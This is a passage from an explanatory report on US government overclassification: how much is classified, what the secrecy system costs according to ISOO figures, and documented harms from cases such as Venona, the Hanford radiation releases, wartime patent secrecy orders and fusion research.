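|---|---|---|
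| Secret, Confidential and Limited Official Use cables | 90% | 11% |
| Secret and Confidential cables, with Limited Official Use left out | 92% | 7% |
| Secret cables among all the others | 62% | 20% |

Souza and colleagues describe the first result as finding 90 percent of classified cables with under 11 percent false positives, meaning that under 11 percent of the cables the program flagged were unclassified. The program wrongly flagged about 19 percent of all the unclassified cables.

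The program missed 38 percent of the Secret cables, even though it was about 97 percent accurate at separating them from the rest. Only about 6 percent of the cables were Secret, so a program that never flagged any would have been about 94 percent accurate.

The study found patterns in officials' decisions. Cables about arms control and troop levels were often Secret, while those about music and meat almost never were. But because the program learned from officials' own markings, it would also have learned any consistent mistakes. If embassies had always marked hotel reservations Secret, predicting that marking would have counted as a success. The study therefore cannot estimate what share of the cables officials overclassified.

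The researchers examined the program's mistakes and reported many examples of both overclassification and underclassification. Hundreds of cables were labeled unclassified in the database although their text showed they had originally been classified. Other cables revealed lapses in handling secrets. The State Department had received one report on Lebanese ceasefire negotiations as Secret and then forwarded it as unclassified. Another unclassified cable repeated what a confidential informant had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

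Overclassification was harder to prove from the text. One Secret cable reported that the embassy in Egypt had reserved hotel rooms for two visitors and would send someone to meet them. Souza and colleagues caution that even a routine travel booking may be part of a sensitive mission.

The collection includes no Top Secret cables, and the researchers had to leave out any cables whose text the government still withheld. The database had also lost the text of 22 percent of Secret cables, compared with 6.5 percent of the least sensitive messages.

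Souza and colleagues pointed out that the government had never published a controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. Researchers could have several officials independently classify the same documents to measure how much the decision depends on who makes it. Officials trained in the same habits could still agree to classify documents that don't need it.

### How much does the government classify now?

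The most recent official totals are old and hard to interpret. They count classification actions, and one action may cover a one-page memo or a report of several hundred pages. Agencies have also estimated their totals from samples taken at different times and for different periods. Several agencies told the Moynihan Commission that they did little to check the figures they reported.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) described about 3 million new classification actions a year as an all-time "low". ISOO's last count, about 49 million for 2017, is more than thirteen times the total for 1995, but the government did not necessarily have thirteen times as many secrets. Blanton attributes much of the growth to computers, which let employees reproduce classified information endlessly without anyone making an original classification decision.

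ISOO no longer publishes these totals, so no current official count shows whether classification is rising or falling. Without the totals, even a reliable estimate of the overclassified share could not be converted into a number of documents.

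## How much money does the secrecy system cost?

The last government-wide estimate of the cost of protecting classified information was nearly $20 billion, for 2017. Federal agencies estimated that they spent $18.39 billion, and contractors spent about $1.5 billion more. The Information Security Oversight Office, which collected these figures, has since stopped publishing a total and has called the agencies' way of estimating costs useless. Even an accurate total would not show what overclassification costs, because the same guards, computers and background checks protect both necessary and needless secrets.

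### What the Moynihan Commission could measure

Congress's auditors first tried to measure the cost of classification in 1972, and again in 1993. A year later the Joint Security Commission still called security costs "an elusive target". According to the Moynihan Commission's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its report, the estimates improved after Congress ordered two surveys of federal agencies. The first, released in April 1994, put the government's costs at about $2.27 billion for the previous year. The second put them at roughly $2.7 billion a year for 1995 and 1996.

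The figures for industry were much less reliable. In 1989 a trade association of aerospace companies extrapolated from 14 large firms and estimated that contractors spent $13.8 billion on protecting national security information. In 1996 government and industry officials extrapolated from 23 companies and estimated a little over $2.9 billion for 1995. The two groups probably counted different things, since the end of the Cold War can hardly explain a fall of almost four fifths.

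The Commission added the government and industry estimates and concluded that the country had spent over $5.6 billion protecting classified information in 1995. The total excluded the CIA, which had classified its answer, as well as counterintelligence and the protection of sensitive but unclassified information. The surveys also did not list declassification separately, so the Commission could not use them to compare the costs of keeping and releasing secrets.

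The Commission insisted that any serious evaluation of secrecy take into account what it called intangible costs, such as bad decisions that outside critics might have caught. It considered these costs "difficult, if not impossible, to quantify" precisely, and did not try to put a price on them.

The Commission also pointed to the expense of changing the rules. Each new executive order required agencies to retrain employees and change computer systems, usually without a budget for it. After Clinton's 1995 order, the National Security Agency (NSA) postponed updating its software because it expected more changes and wanted to pay for them all at once. Well over a year later, nearly every NSA intelligence report the Commission examined still carried the open-ended marking from Reagan's order, even though Clinton's order had abolished that marking.

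### The official figures, 1995 to 2017

ISOO published cost estimates regularly for the next two decades. The table shows figures for selected fiscal years in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The 1995 figures are the Moynihan Commission's. The 2007 and 2016 figures come from ISOO's *2007 Cost Report* and its *Report to the President* for 2016. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, relayed ISOO's figures for 2011. For 2017, the government figure comes from the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018), and the industry figure comes from a trade-press article, FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018).

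| Fiscal year | Government | Industry | Total | Main intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 | CIA left out |
| 2007 | 8.65 | 1.26 | 9.91 | Left out |
| 2011 | 11.36 | 1.2 | 12.56 | Left out |
| 2016 | 16.89 | 1.27 | 18.16 | Included |
| 2017 | 18.39 | 1.5 | 19.9 | Included |

Part of the increase comes from counting more agencies. FCW reported that government spending had almost doubled since 2009, but the earlier figures omitted the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies, which classified their own costs. *"Top Secret America" Price Tag at Record High* (Khan, 2012) cites a *New York Times* estimate that including them would have raised the 2011 government figure from $11.36 billion to about $13 billion. By 2016 ISOO was including these agencies' costs, which came to $2.38 billion. Without them, the government's costs that year were about $14.5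 billion, still about 68 percent more than in 2007.

ISOO's report for 2016 also breaks down the government's spending by purpose:

| Component, 2016 | Billions of dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information systems | 6.36 | Securing the computers and networks that hold secrets |
| Management, oversight and planning | 4.27 | Running and supervising security programs |
| Physical security | 2.43 | Alarms, cameras and controlled entrances |
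| Personnel security | 2.38 | Clearances and background investigations |
| Training | 0.73 | Teaching employees the rules |
| Classification management | 0.38 | Identifying, tracking, storing and destroying classified information |
| Operations security and searches for listening devices | 0.21 | Keeping adversaries from learning about sensitive activities |
| Declassification | 0.11 | Reviewing and releasing information |

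A small remainder covers items specific to individual agencies. The report has no such breakdown for industry, because companies keep their accounts differently from the government. The industry total was an estimate based on a sample of companies that volunteered.

Agencies did not have to trace every dollar because, as ISOO explained in its 2011 *Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities*, demanding exact answers would be "cost prohibitive". Under the instructions in the CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates*, an agency should include a resource if at least 51 percent of it went to classification-related work. An agency would therefore count a security officer who spent 55 percent of the year on classified material and omit one who spent 45 percent. A reorganization that moved many employees across that threshold would change the reported cost even if the agency's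 spending stayed the same.

Some of the yearly changes in reported costs did not reflect real changes in spending. In 1997 the government's estimate rose by 28 percent while industry's fell by 73 percent, according to ISOO's *1997 Annual Report*, and ISOO attributed the government's increase largely to better estimating. One agency overstated its 2002 costs by about $76 million, according to a correction in ISOO's *Most Recent Updates/Additions*. About $65 million of that error was for declassification, more than the $44 million ISOO reported for all declassification in 2007. In 2016 the cost of management, oversight and planning rose by $1.8 billion, or 73 percent, partly because one agency better understood what belonged in the category.

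### Why ISOO stopped publishing a total

The last total ISOO published was for 2017. Its next annual report, the *2018 Report to the President*, published in August 2019, had no cost estimate. ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, told the president that he had dropped the old statistical format after his staff analyzed the data agencies had supplied. He wanted methods that were "uniform and accurate" and suited to electronic records, and he expected the change to take several years. He was referring to agencies' statistics in general and did not mention costs specifically.

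William Fischer, the acting director, was more explicit in ISOO's report for 2023, dated April 2024. For three years ISOO had asked agencies the same question about how much they spent investigating people for clearances. They reported $1.5 billion for 2021, just over $714 million for 2022 and just under $300 million for 2023. Fischer accepted that spending might really have halved twice, but thought it more likely that agencies lacked a standard method and counted differently each year, "rendering the current agency cost estimating process useless".

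The figure rose again to just over $983 million for 2024. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), ISOO said it could not tell whether the swings came from accounting or from real changes in spending. Its director, Michael Thomas, warned in the report that overclassification and other long-standing problems erode public trust and endanger national security, but he did not estimate their cost. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which ISOO staffs, named overclassification as one of its priorities for the previous year, but it gave no cost figure either.

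ISOO stopped publishing the total just after it reached its highest level in the series. The figures for clearance investigations make bad data a more convincing explanation than a wish to hide the total. But the data had been bad for decades, and as late as its report for 2016 ISOO maintained that its method "consistently provided a good indication of the trends in total cost". It is unclear whether the estimates got worse after that or ISOO merely became more candid about them.

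The federal regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, still requires ISOO to "report these cost estimates annually to the President". ISOO continues to collect several kinds of cost data, but its report for 2024 gives dollar figures only for clearance investigations. The report also includes employee counts, which should be easier to produce than budget allocations. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,877 full-time employees working on declassification in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024. The drop of about a quarter could be a real cut or another change in how agencies count.

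### Why the total is not the cost of overclassification

The total covers all classified information, including the identities of spies and the designs of weapons, which the government would have to pay to protect even if officials stopped misclassifying information. The Federation of American Scientists noted in a commentary that ISOO gave no opinion in its report on whether the 2007 figure, $9.91 billion, was too much, too little or the right amount.

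ISOO acknowledged in its report for 2016 that many of the expenses in the total would continue without any classification, because agencies also have to protect their employees, buildings and computers. A military laboratory, for example, would presumably keep its fence and guards if all its research were public, since it would still have equipment worth stealing.

Some costs depend on how much is classified, but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose an agency keeps 1,000 Secret files in a vault with an alarm and a night guard. If reviewers find that 300 of the files never needed protection and release them, the agency still needs all three for the other 700. It saves the time employees spent tracking the 300 files, and perhaps a few cabinets. It saves the cost of the vault only if it can move the remaining files somewhere else. A document that officials downgrade from Top Secret to Secret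 also still needs a safe, though the storage requirements are less strict.

**An illustration with assumed figures.** Suppose the secrecy system costs $18 billion a year and 30 percent of classified material does not need classification. The annual saving from correcting this would be:

saving = total cost × needless share × share of the cost that varies with volume

If all costs rose in proportion to volume, the last term would be 1 and the saving would be $18 billion × 0.30 = $5.4 billion. If half the cost were fixed, only $9 billion would vary with volume, and the saving would be $9 billion × 0.30 = $2.7 billion. Claiming that overclassification costs 30 percent of the total therefore assumes that none of the cost is fixed. The calculation also assumes that needless secrets cost as much to protect as necessary ones, and it leaves out the one-time expense of identifying the needless ones.

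Nobody has measured how much of the real cost is fixed. In 2016 the two costs most directly tied to documents, classification management and declassification, were about $490 million, or 3 percent of the government's secrecy costs. If only that share varied with the volume of classified material, the saving in the illustration would be about $160 million. This is probably too low, because over several years an agency with fewer secrets could also clear fewer people and run smaller classified networks. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, argued that some essential security costs are fixed but overclassification probably adds to the rest.

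In the official figures, cost does not closely follow the number of classification decisions. Agencies reported more than thirteen times as many classification actions in 2017 as in 1995, while the reported cost was about three and a half times as high, even before adjusting for inflation. Between 2016 and 2017, the estimated number of derivative decisions fell from about 55 million to 49 million, yet the government's costs rose by 9 percent. Both the counts and the costs are unreliable, so these comparisons can't show what share of the cost is fixed. But they are a reason to distrust any estimate of the cost of overclassification that multiplies the total cost by the overclassified share.

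That share is even less certain. If half the cost is fixed, the lowest published estimate, 1.5 percent, implies a saving of $135 million a year, and the highest, about 90 percent, implies $8.1 billion. Better accounting at ISOO would do little to narrow this range without a better audit of what officials classify.

The security budget also omits other losses caused by secrecy. If a scientist spends six months repeating a classified experiment she was not allowed to read about, her salary appears in a research budget. If an official makes a worse decision because a colleague could not show him a report, no agency records an expense. Aftergood argued in the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* that the financial costs, then $7.5 billion a year, "pale in comparison" with the operational and political harm. He offered no figure for that harm, so his ranking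 is a judgment. If he is right, though, overclassification could do serious harm even if reducing it would save very little money.

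## What has excessive secrecy cost in decisions, science and public safety?

Secrecy hid radiation releases and medical experiments from the people they affected, and during the Second World War it stopped some companies from selling their own inventions. These are the best-documented harms. The evidence is weaker for the more famous charge that secrecy misled American leaders about Soviet spies and the Soviet economy.

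### What did Truman know about Soviet spies?

In 1943 the US Army began trying to decipher the cables that Soviet representatives in America sent to Moscow. The cipher should have been unbreakable, but Moscow had reused some of its "one-time" pads, keys that are secure only if each is used once. Army codebreakers read their first message in December 1946. The project, later called Venona, decrypted about 2,900 messages, which showed that Soviet agents had worked inside the wartime American government. Alger Hiss, a State Department official, and Harry Dexter White, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, appeared in them under cover names.

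Moynihan argued that officials guarded the Venona secret so closely that it lost its value. He wrote that the FBI kept most of the material in its director's vault, that the CIA learned of the project only in 1952, and that President Harry Truman never learned of it. In 1948 Truman dismissed the accusations against White as a "red herring". Moynihan believed that if Truman had seen the proof, the Democrats would not have defended Hiss, and Senator Joseph McCarthy would have had less to exploit.

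The main evidence on whether Truman knew about Venona is an FBI memorandum of October 1949. Michael Warner, the CIA's deputy historian, examined it in *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000). Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the military's codebreaking agency, wanted to tell Truman and the head of the CIA about Venona. General Carter Clarke, his subordinate, objected, and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke. But Bradley also said he would advise the president himself if the contents required it. The memorandum shows that generals restricted the information, but not that Bradley kept it from Truman.

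Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists found later FBI papers that complicate Moynihan's account. In October 1950 the FBI sent Truman's top intelligence adviser, Admiral Sidney Souers, a "carefully paraphrased" report identifying White as a Soviet spy. Warner accepted that Venona material had almost certainly reached the White House, but found no sign in Truman's papers that it had reached the president. Truman was then dealing with Chinese soldiers in Korea, a difficult election and an attempt on his life. Warner thought Souers had probably not troubled him with another report about White.

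Jerrold and Leona Schecter gave the opposite account in a 2002 book. They wrote that Clarke told Truman about the codebreaking in June 1945, that Truman said it sounded "like a fairy story", and that Bradley later named Hiss and White to him. The columnist Robert Novak checked their footnotes for the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003) and found that these claims all came from Oliver Kirby, a retired codebreaker who had never spoken to Truman. White House records confirm that Clarke met Truman that June. But the codebreakers did not read a message until eighteen months later, so Clarke could hardly have described what the cables revealed.

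Even a full briefing might not have changed Truman's mind. Moynihan himself called the president "almost willfully obtuse" about American Communism. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had also damaged his own credibility in 1946 by sending one of Truman's confidants a list of supposed members of a Soviet spy ring, with Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, at the top. The list also named real spies, but its absurd accusations made it easy to ignore.

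Secrecy's harm to public debate is easier to show. William Weisband, an American cipher clerk, told Moscow about Venona in 1948, and by 1949 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, was receiving summaries of the decrypts. From then on, Soviet intelligence knew more about the project than American voters did. The government still withheld the messages until 1995, while Americans argued about the guilt of Hiss and of Julius Rosenberg, who had been executed for spying.

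According to the History News Network, Moynihan thought publishing the messages in 1950 would have convinced the left that the spying was real and prevented McCarthy's excesses. This is speculation, since McCarthy could also have cited the messages as proof that he was right.

Robert Louis Benson and Warner, who edited the government's history of Venona, defended the original decision. They wrote that with a war in Korea and a larger one possible, officials almost certainly thought any codebreaking advantage was too valuable to give up, even if Moscow already knew about it. This defense is reasonable for 1950, because publication would have shown Moscow exactly which messages the Americans could read, but it is much less convincing for the fifteen years after the project ended in 1980.

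### Did secrecy distort estimates of the Soviet economy?

Moynihan also accused the CIA of misleading presidents about the Soviet economy for decades. He said that the agency had estimated the economy at about three times its real size, and that in the 1980s the United States had gone into debt to arm itself against a collapsing country. In *The Cult of Secrecy*, a sympathetic review of Moynihan's 1998 book on secrecy, Weinstein explains that secrecy mattered because a public debate might have corrected the estimates.

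But the CIA published many of its estimates. According to the CIA, its director, Allen Dulles, presented the growth figures to Congress in open testimony in November 1959, and newspapers reported them. The agency estimated that the Soviet economy grew 6.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1958. Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist and the leading academic specialist, estimated 6.8 percent. In *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, Treml thought the CIA was unique among the major intelligence agencies in how widely it shared its economic research, and concluded that Moynihan's complaint about a "culture of secrecy" did not apply to that research.

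The CIA also noticed the Soviet decline. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) reports that in January 1964 the agency announced a sharp slowdown. Soviet growth, which it put at 6 to 10 percent a year during the 1950s, had dropped below 2.5 percent in both 1962 and 1963. In 1984 the agency estimated Soviet output at 55 percent of America's, down from 58 percent in 1975. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA's figures for the size of the economy were probably too high, but he considers the evidence for a threefold error quite weak. A panel of outside economists that reviewed the agency's work for the House intelligence committee in 1991 criticized the method for comparing the two economies but found that the CIA had regularly reported the decline in growth.

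The size of the Soviet economy was also hard to measure for reasons that had little to do with American secrecy. In *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest, Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson defended the agency but conceded that it had pursued "false precision" by trying to decide whether growth was 2.0 or 2.5 percent. Without market prices, an analyst cannot easily value a warehouse of unsold, badly made shoes. Outside economists faced the same problem, which helps explain why publishing the estimates did not settle the argument.

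Secrecy did far more damage to economic analysis inside the Soviet Union. Treml describes how Soviet economists could cite only statistics that the authorities had published or approved, however distorted, while officials ran a large secret program to translate Western studies of the Soviet economy for their superiors. Moynihan believed that the country declined partly because its leaders rarely knew what was going on. Trachtenberg disagrees, arguing that Soviet leaders came to understand their economic problems much as Western analysts did. If he is right, ignorance does not explain why they failed to fix those problems.

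A better example from Moynihan is the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The planners hoped to provoke an uprising against Fidel Castro. A year earlier, the American researcher Lloyd Free had surveyed 1,000 Cubans and reported that they were unlikely to abandon their "present overwhelming allegiance" to him. Free's findings were public, and government agencies received copies. The invasion went ahead, and no uprising followed.

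Moynihan suspected that officials would have taken the survey more seriously if it had been classified. He could not show this, because planners who badly want an operation may ignore secret warnings too. But secrecy kept the plan from outside experts such as Free, who could have told the government that its central assumption was wrong.

### What did agencies fail to share before September 11?

The September 11 commission found that intelligence agencies had not shared information that other parts of the government needed. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a visa to enter the United States. By March it had a report that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not ask for either man to be put on a watchlist until August 2001. Less than three weeks later, both men helped hijack the plane that struck the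 Pentagon.

This was a failure to share information, but it is a poor example of overclassification. The intelligence about two suspected terrorists deserved protection, but too few people with clearances received it. Secrecy rules were only part of the reason. CIA officers neglected the watchlist, and FBI employees misunderstood legal restrictions on passing intelligence to criminal investigators. Declassifying millions of harmless documents would not have corrected either mistake.

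The commission blamed the "need to know" principle more generally. Aftergood, writing for the Center for American Progress, explained that the principle relies on officials to know in advance who will need a piece of information. An airport security manager cannot request a report about hijackings if she doesn't know it exists, and the analyst who wrote it may never think of her. The commission wanted agencies to accept a duty to share what they collected.

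Aftergood gave the example of intelligence from the 1990s that al-Qaeda planned to hijack airplanes. It appeared in the president's daily briefing but did not circulate widely. He suggested that sharing it more widely might have led to permanent changes in airport security. The commission thought that if people had known more about the danger, public opinion might have been different, which could have changed the choices open to a president. But neither a warning nor public alarm would necessarily have led to the right precautions.

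In August 2001, the FBI detained Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had been taking flying lessons in Minnesota, but did not publicize the arrest. Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the organizers of the September 11 plot, later told interrogators that its leaders might have cancelled the attack if they had heard about the arrest. His statement is far from proof, because he was a prisoner describing what other people might have done. But it suggests that publicity, which officials usually treat as a risk, could have protected the country.

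Defenders of the need-to-know rule reply that each additional reader might leak. After 2001, the State Department made many of its cables available to more people through a military network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst, copied more than 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, a group that publishes secret documents. The department then cut off the military network's access to its database. Wider sharing can prevent failures caused by withheld information, but it can also lead to leaks, and we can't tell from the September 11 case which is more common.

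### Radiation hidden from the public

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic program injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients to study how the body retains and excretes it. The patients generally did not know what the injections contained. In April 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed that documents about human experiments be classified Secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. An advisory committee appointed by Bill Clinton published a full account in 1995, after all the patients had died.

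The 1947 instruction makes this the clearest case of needless secrecy because the official wrote down the reason for classifying, and it had nothing to do with foreign enemies. Investigators usually have to guess at such reasons. Secrecy kept patients and their families from seeking medical advice or compensation, and it kept outsiders from objecting to later experiments. It did not cause the injections, which doctors could have given openly if the rules were too weak to stop them.

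The government also kept releases of radioactive material secret. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment known as the Green Run, which was meant to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released fewer than 30 curies of radioactive iodine. In the mid-1940s, Hanford's routine operations had released far more iodine than the Green Run did. People who lived downwind learned about these releases in 1986, when the Department of Energy made thousands of pages of records public.

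A timely warning could have reduced the harm. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and people absorb it mainly by drinking fresh milk from cows that have eaten contaminated grass. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so during the grazing season families could have avoided much of the exposure by giving up local milk for several weeks. It is less certain how much illness this would have prevented, because a federal study of more than 3,000 people who had been children near Hanford found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease.

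Officials had a security reason for hiding Hanford's emissions, because a foreign analyst who knew how much iodine the plant released could estimate how much plutonium it made. That could justify withholding the exact figures in the 1940s, but it does not explain why officials could not have given farmers general advice about milk, or why they kept the figures secret for another forty years.

Classification contributed less to the harm from nuclear tests in Nevada. The government announced many of the tests, and people in Utah could see the clouds, but officials assured them they were safe. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent for failing to monitor the fallout and warn people adequately. An appeals court reversed the ruling three years later because the law shielded such policy decisions from lawsuits. Congress created a compensation program in 1990. Much of the harm came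 from false reassurance, which officials can give without classifying anything, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to contradict them.

The concealment later made the Energy Department's work harder. In 1996 the department convened the Openness Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists, lawyers and executives. Its 1997 report, *Responsible Openness*, concluded that revelations about human experiments and environmental releases had created "enormous suspicion". The department needed communities to accept new plants, waste sites and shipments of radioactive material, but people who believed it had hidden past accidents had little reason to trust its promises about future ones.

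The panel offered no polls or other measurements of this mistrust, and people may oppose a nuclear waste site whatever they think of the department's honesty. It also found that most of the department's documents were already unclassified, but that the department could not find many of them. Citizens whose requests went unanswered tended to suspect something sinister, even if the cause was bad filing.

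The panel still favored strict secrecy for weapon designs, even old ones. The radiation cases are consistent with that position, because telling a patient that she had received plutonium, or a farmer that his milk was contaminated, would not have revealed how to build a bomb.

### What happened to inventions the government made secret?

The best measurements of how secrecy harms science come from patents. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can have the patent office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if publication would endanger national security. This secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency that asked for it can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can appeal.

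The government rarely uses this power now. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 secrecy orders on 5.8 million applications, about one for every 5,000. During the Second World War, under an earlier law that set no time limit and allowed no appeal, it issued roughly one for every 25. Inventors who broke an order faced up to two years in prison.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the wartime patent secrecy program to measure how secrecy affects invention. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and on November 30, 1945, it cancelled nearly all those still in force. Gross found 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after the war. His comparison groups included 13,131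 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not restricted.

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore relied on the mass cancellation of secrecy orders. An invention that became secret in 1941 usually stayed so for several years, while one from early 1945 was free within months. If secrecy slows later research, the early secret patents should do worse relative to comparable open ones than the late secret patents do.

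Gross found that, among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after allowing for differences between technologies and years. Patents that officials had considered but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. Other inventors eventually returned to the ideas, so secrecy seems to have delayed work on them but not prevented it.

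Gross found no such effect for companies working for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that organized wartime research. These companies had a government customer and could get permission to share secret inventions with suppliers. The effect also disappears when both groups are combined, so it would be wrong to say that secrecy slowed American invention in general.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Gross studied companies that had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. He measured how their chance of patenting in an affected field changed from the early 1930s to the postwar years, and whether it fell further where officials had made more of their applications secret. The table gives the estimated difference in this change, in percentage points, between a company with all its wartime applications in a field under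 secrecy and one with almost none.

| Companies | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With government research contracts | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −67 | −65 | −40 |

The figures for government contractors are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. As a typical case, suppose officials made half of one company's applications secret and a tenth of another's. The first company would be about 11 percentage points less likely than the second to patent in that field in the late 1940s (0.4 × 27). Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many did change their research, because small companies reacted most, even though large ones find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

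Gross tested whether secrecy kept products off the market by searching the catalogs of Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, for 572 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence comes from one company, and customers may have found substitutes elsewhere.

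Gross also found evidence that the orders worked. He tracked how often new terms from secret patents appeared in other patents and in millions of digitized books. Their use did not rise relative to that of new terms from open patents until 1945, when it jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. Wartime censorship and military classification restricted the same subjects and eased at about the same time, so the secrecy orders were not solely responsible. The method also cannot detect espionage, because spies do not publish what they steal.

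The study does not show whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harm, because nobody has a comparable measurement of what Germany and Japan would have done with the information. It also does not estimate the total damage to American technology. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so any overall loss may have been small. A program that lasted decades, or covered more of the civilian economy, might have done much more harm.

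### The opening of fusion research

Research on nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, shows what can happen when governments make a whole field secret. In 1951, the United States began a classified program to generate electricity from fusion, using magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas in place. Officials wanted it secret because a working reactor would release many neutrons, which could be used to make plutonium for bombs. Britain and the Soviet Union also kept their work secret.

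In 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov surprised his hosts at a British laboratory by lecturing openly on his country's fusion research. The United States and Britain declassified the field in 1958, in time for a conference in Geneva at which the three countries compared their machines. Their scientists found that they had separately tried many of the same designs and had the same problem keeping the gas in place.

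Openness later helped fusion scientists choose between designs. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, and many Western scientists doubted the figures. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the gas temperature, and confirmed the result in 1969. Princeton University's laboratory soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak. Without the visit, American scientists might have spent more years on a less promising design.

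Secrecy about fusion research wasted some effort but probably did not delay fusion power by much. Decades of open research have still not produced a commercial power station, so the physics and engineering were harder obstacles than secrecy. Defenders of the secrecy can also point out that officials opened the field within about seven years, once it was clear that a reactor would not soon make bomb material.

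The government took much longer to open research on laser fusion, which KMS Industries had studied in 1969, because the tiny fuel capsules involve some of the same physics as hydrogen bombs. The Energy Department declassified much of that work only in 1993. The Openness Advisory Panel thought less secrecy would also help the weapons laboratories recruit, since young scientists were less willing than their predecessors to spend their careers "behind the fence".

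### Do needless secrets make real ones harder to keep?

The Moynihan Commission argued that keeping trivial secrets makes people respect serious ones less, which leads to leaks. It based this mainly on officials' impressions, and the documented cases fit the argument only loosely.

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971, lost respect for the classification system. Before leaving office he had his journal reviewed, and officials cleared it with almost no deletions. When the Energy Department reviewed it again years later, Weinstein reports, it removed many passages, including an account of taking his children trick-or-treating on Halloween. Seaborg wrote in a scientific journal that classification had become "arbitrary, capricious, and frivolous", but there is no sign that his loss of respect made him careless with real secrets.

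Officials may also respond to leaks by writing less down. In 1996 a deputy secretary of state told senators that officials had kept a decision about arms shipments to Bosnia off paper because written records were more likely to become public in harmful ways. Moynihan took this as a sign that the secrecy system no longer worked. The deputy secretary evidently did not trust classification to protect his most sensitive business, but he did not blame overclassification for this, and he might have been just as cautious if the government had kept far fewer secrets.

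Venona is hard to reconcile with the theory. Its secrecy was as strict as critics could want, since few people had access and the subject was obviously important, yet Moscow found out within two years of the first decryption. Weisband and Philby were Soviet agents, so contempt for trivial secrets didn't cause the leak. Gross's evidence also fits the theory poorly, since thousands of wartime inventions apparently stayed out of print even though the government had imposed secrecy on an unusually large scale. People may keep secrets more willingly during a war, when they understand the reason and expect the restrictions to end.

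Researchers do not appear to have tested the theory by comparing offices that sharply reduced what they classified with similar offices that did not. Such a test would be difficult because agencies rarely discover every leak and often classify those they find.

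## Why does overclassification persist, and which reforms have reduced it?

Overclassification persists mainly because agencies punish officials for releasing secrets but rarely for needlessly keeping information secret. The reforms with the largest measured results either made release automatic or had the backing of a department head who could order it. Rules that only told officials to classify more carefully have had little measurable effect.

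### Why officials prefer to classify

The commission on the September 11 attacks wrote in 2004 that an employee who shares too much risks prosecution, a lawsuit or discipline at work and gains little by sharing, but that "no one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information". Amey quoted the passage to a House committee on behalf of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, in *Testimony of Scott Amey about the Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy*.

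Amey also described the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who in 2003 received a text message, with no restrictive marking, saying the government was taking marshals off some flights during a hijacking alert. His superiors would not act, so he told a reporter, and officials later admitted the plan was a mistake. The Transportation Security Administration fired him in April 2006 and labeled the message sensitive four months later. He won his case in the Supreme Court in 2015. The message was never classified, but a colleague who followed the case would have had good reason to mark everything.

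Amey argued that senior officials such as CIA director David Petraeus suffered little for mishandling secrets. If he is right, fear of punishment is strongest among ordinary employees, who do most of the derivative marking. The 2009 order on classification allows penalties for both leaks and needless classification, but the latter seldom attracts attention.

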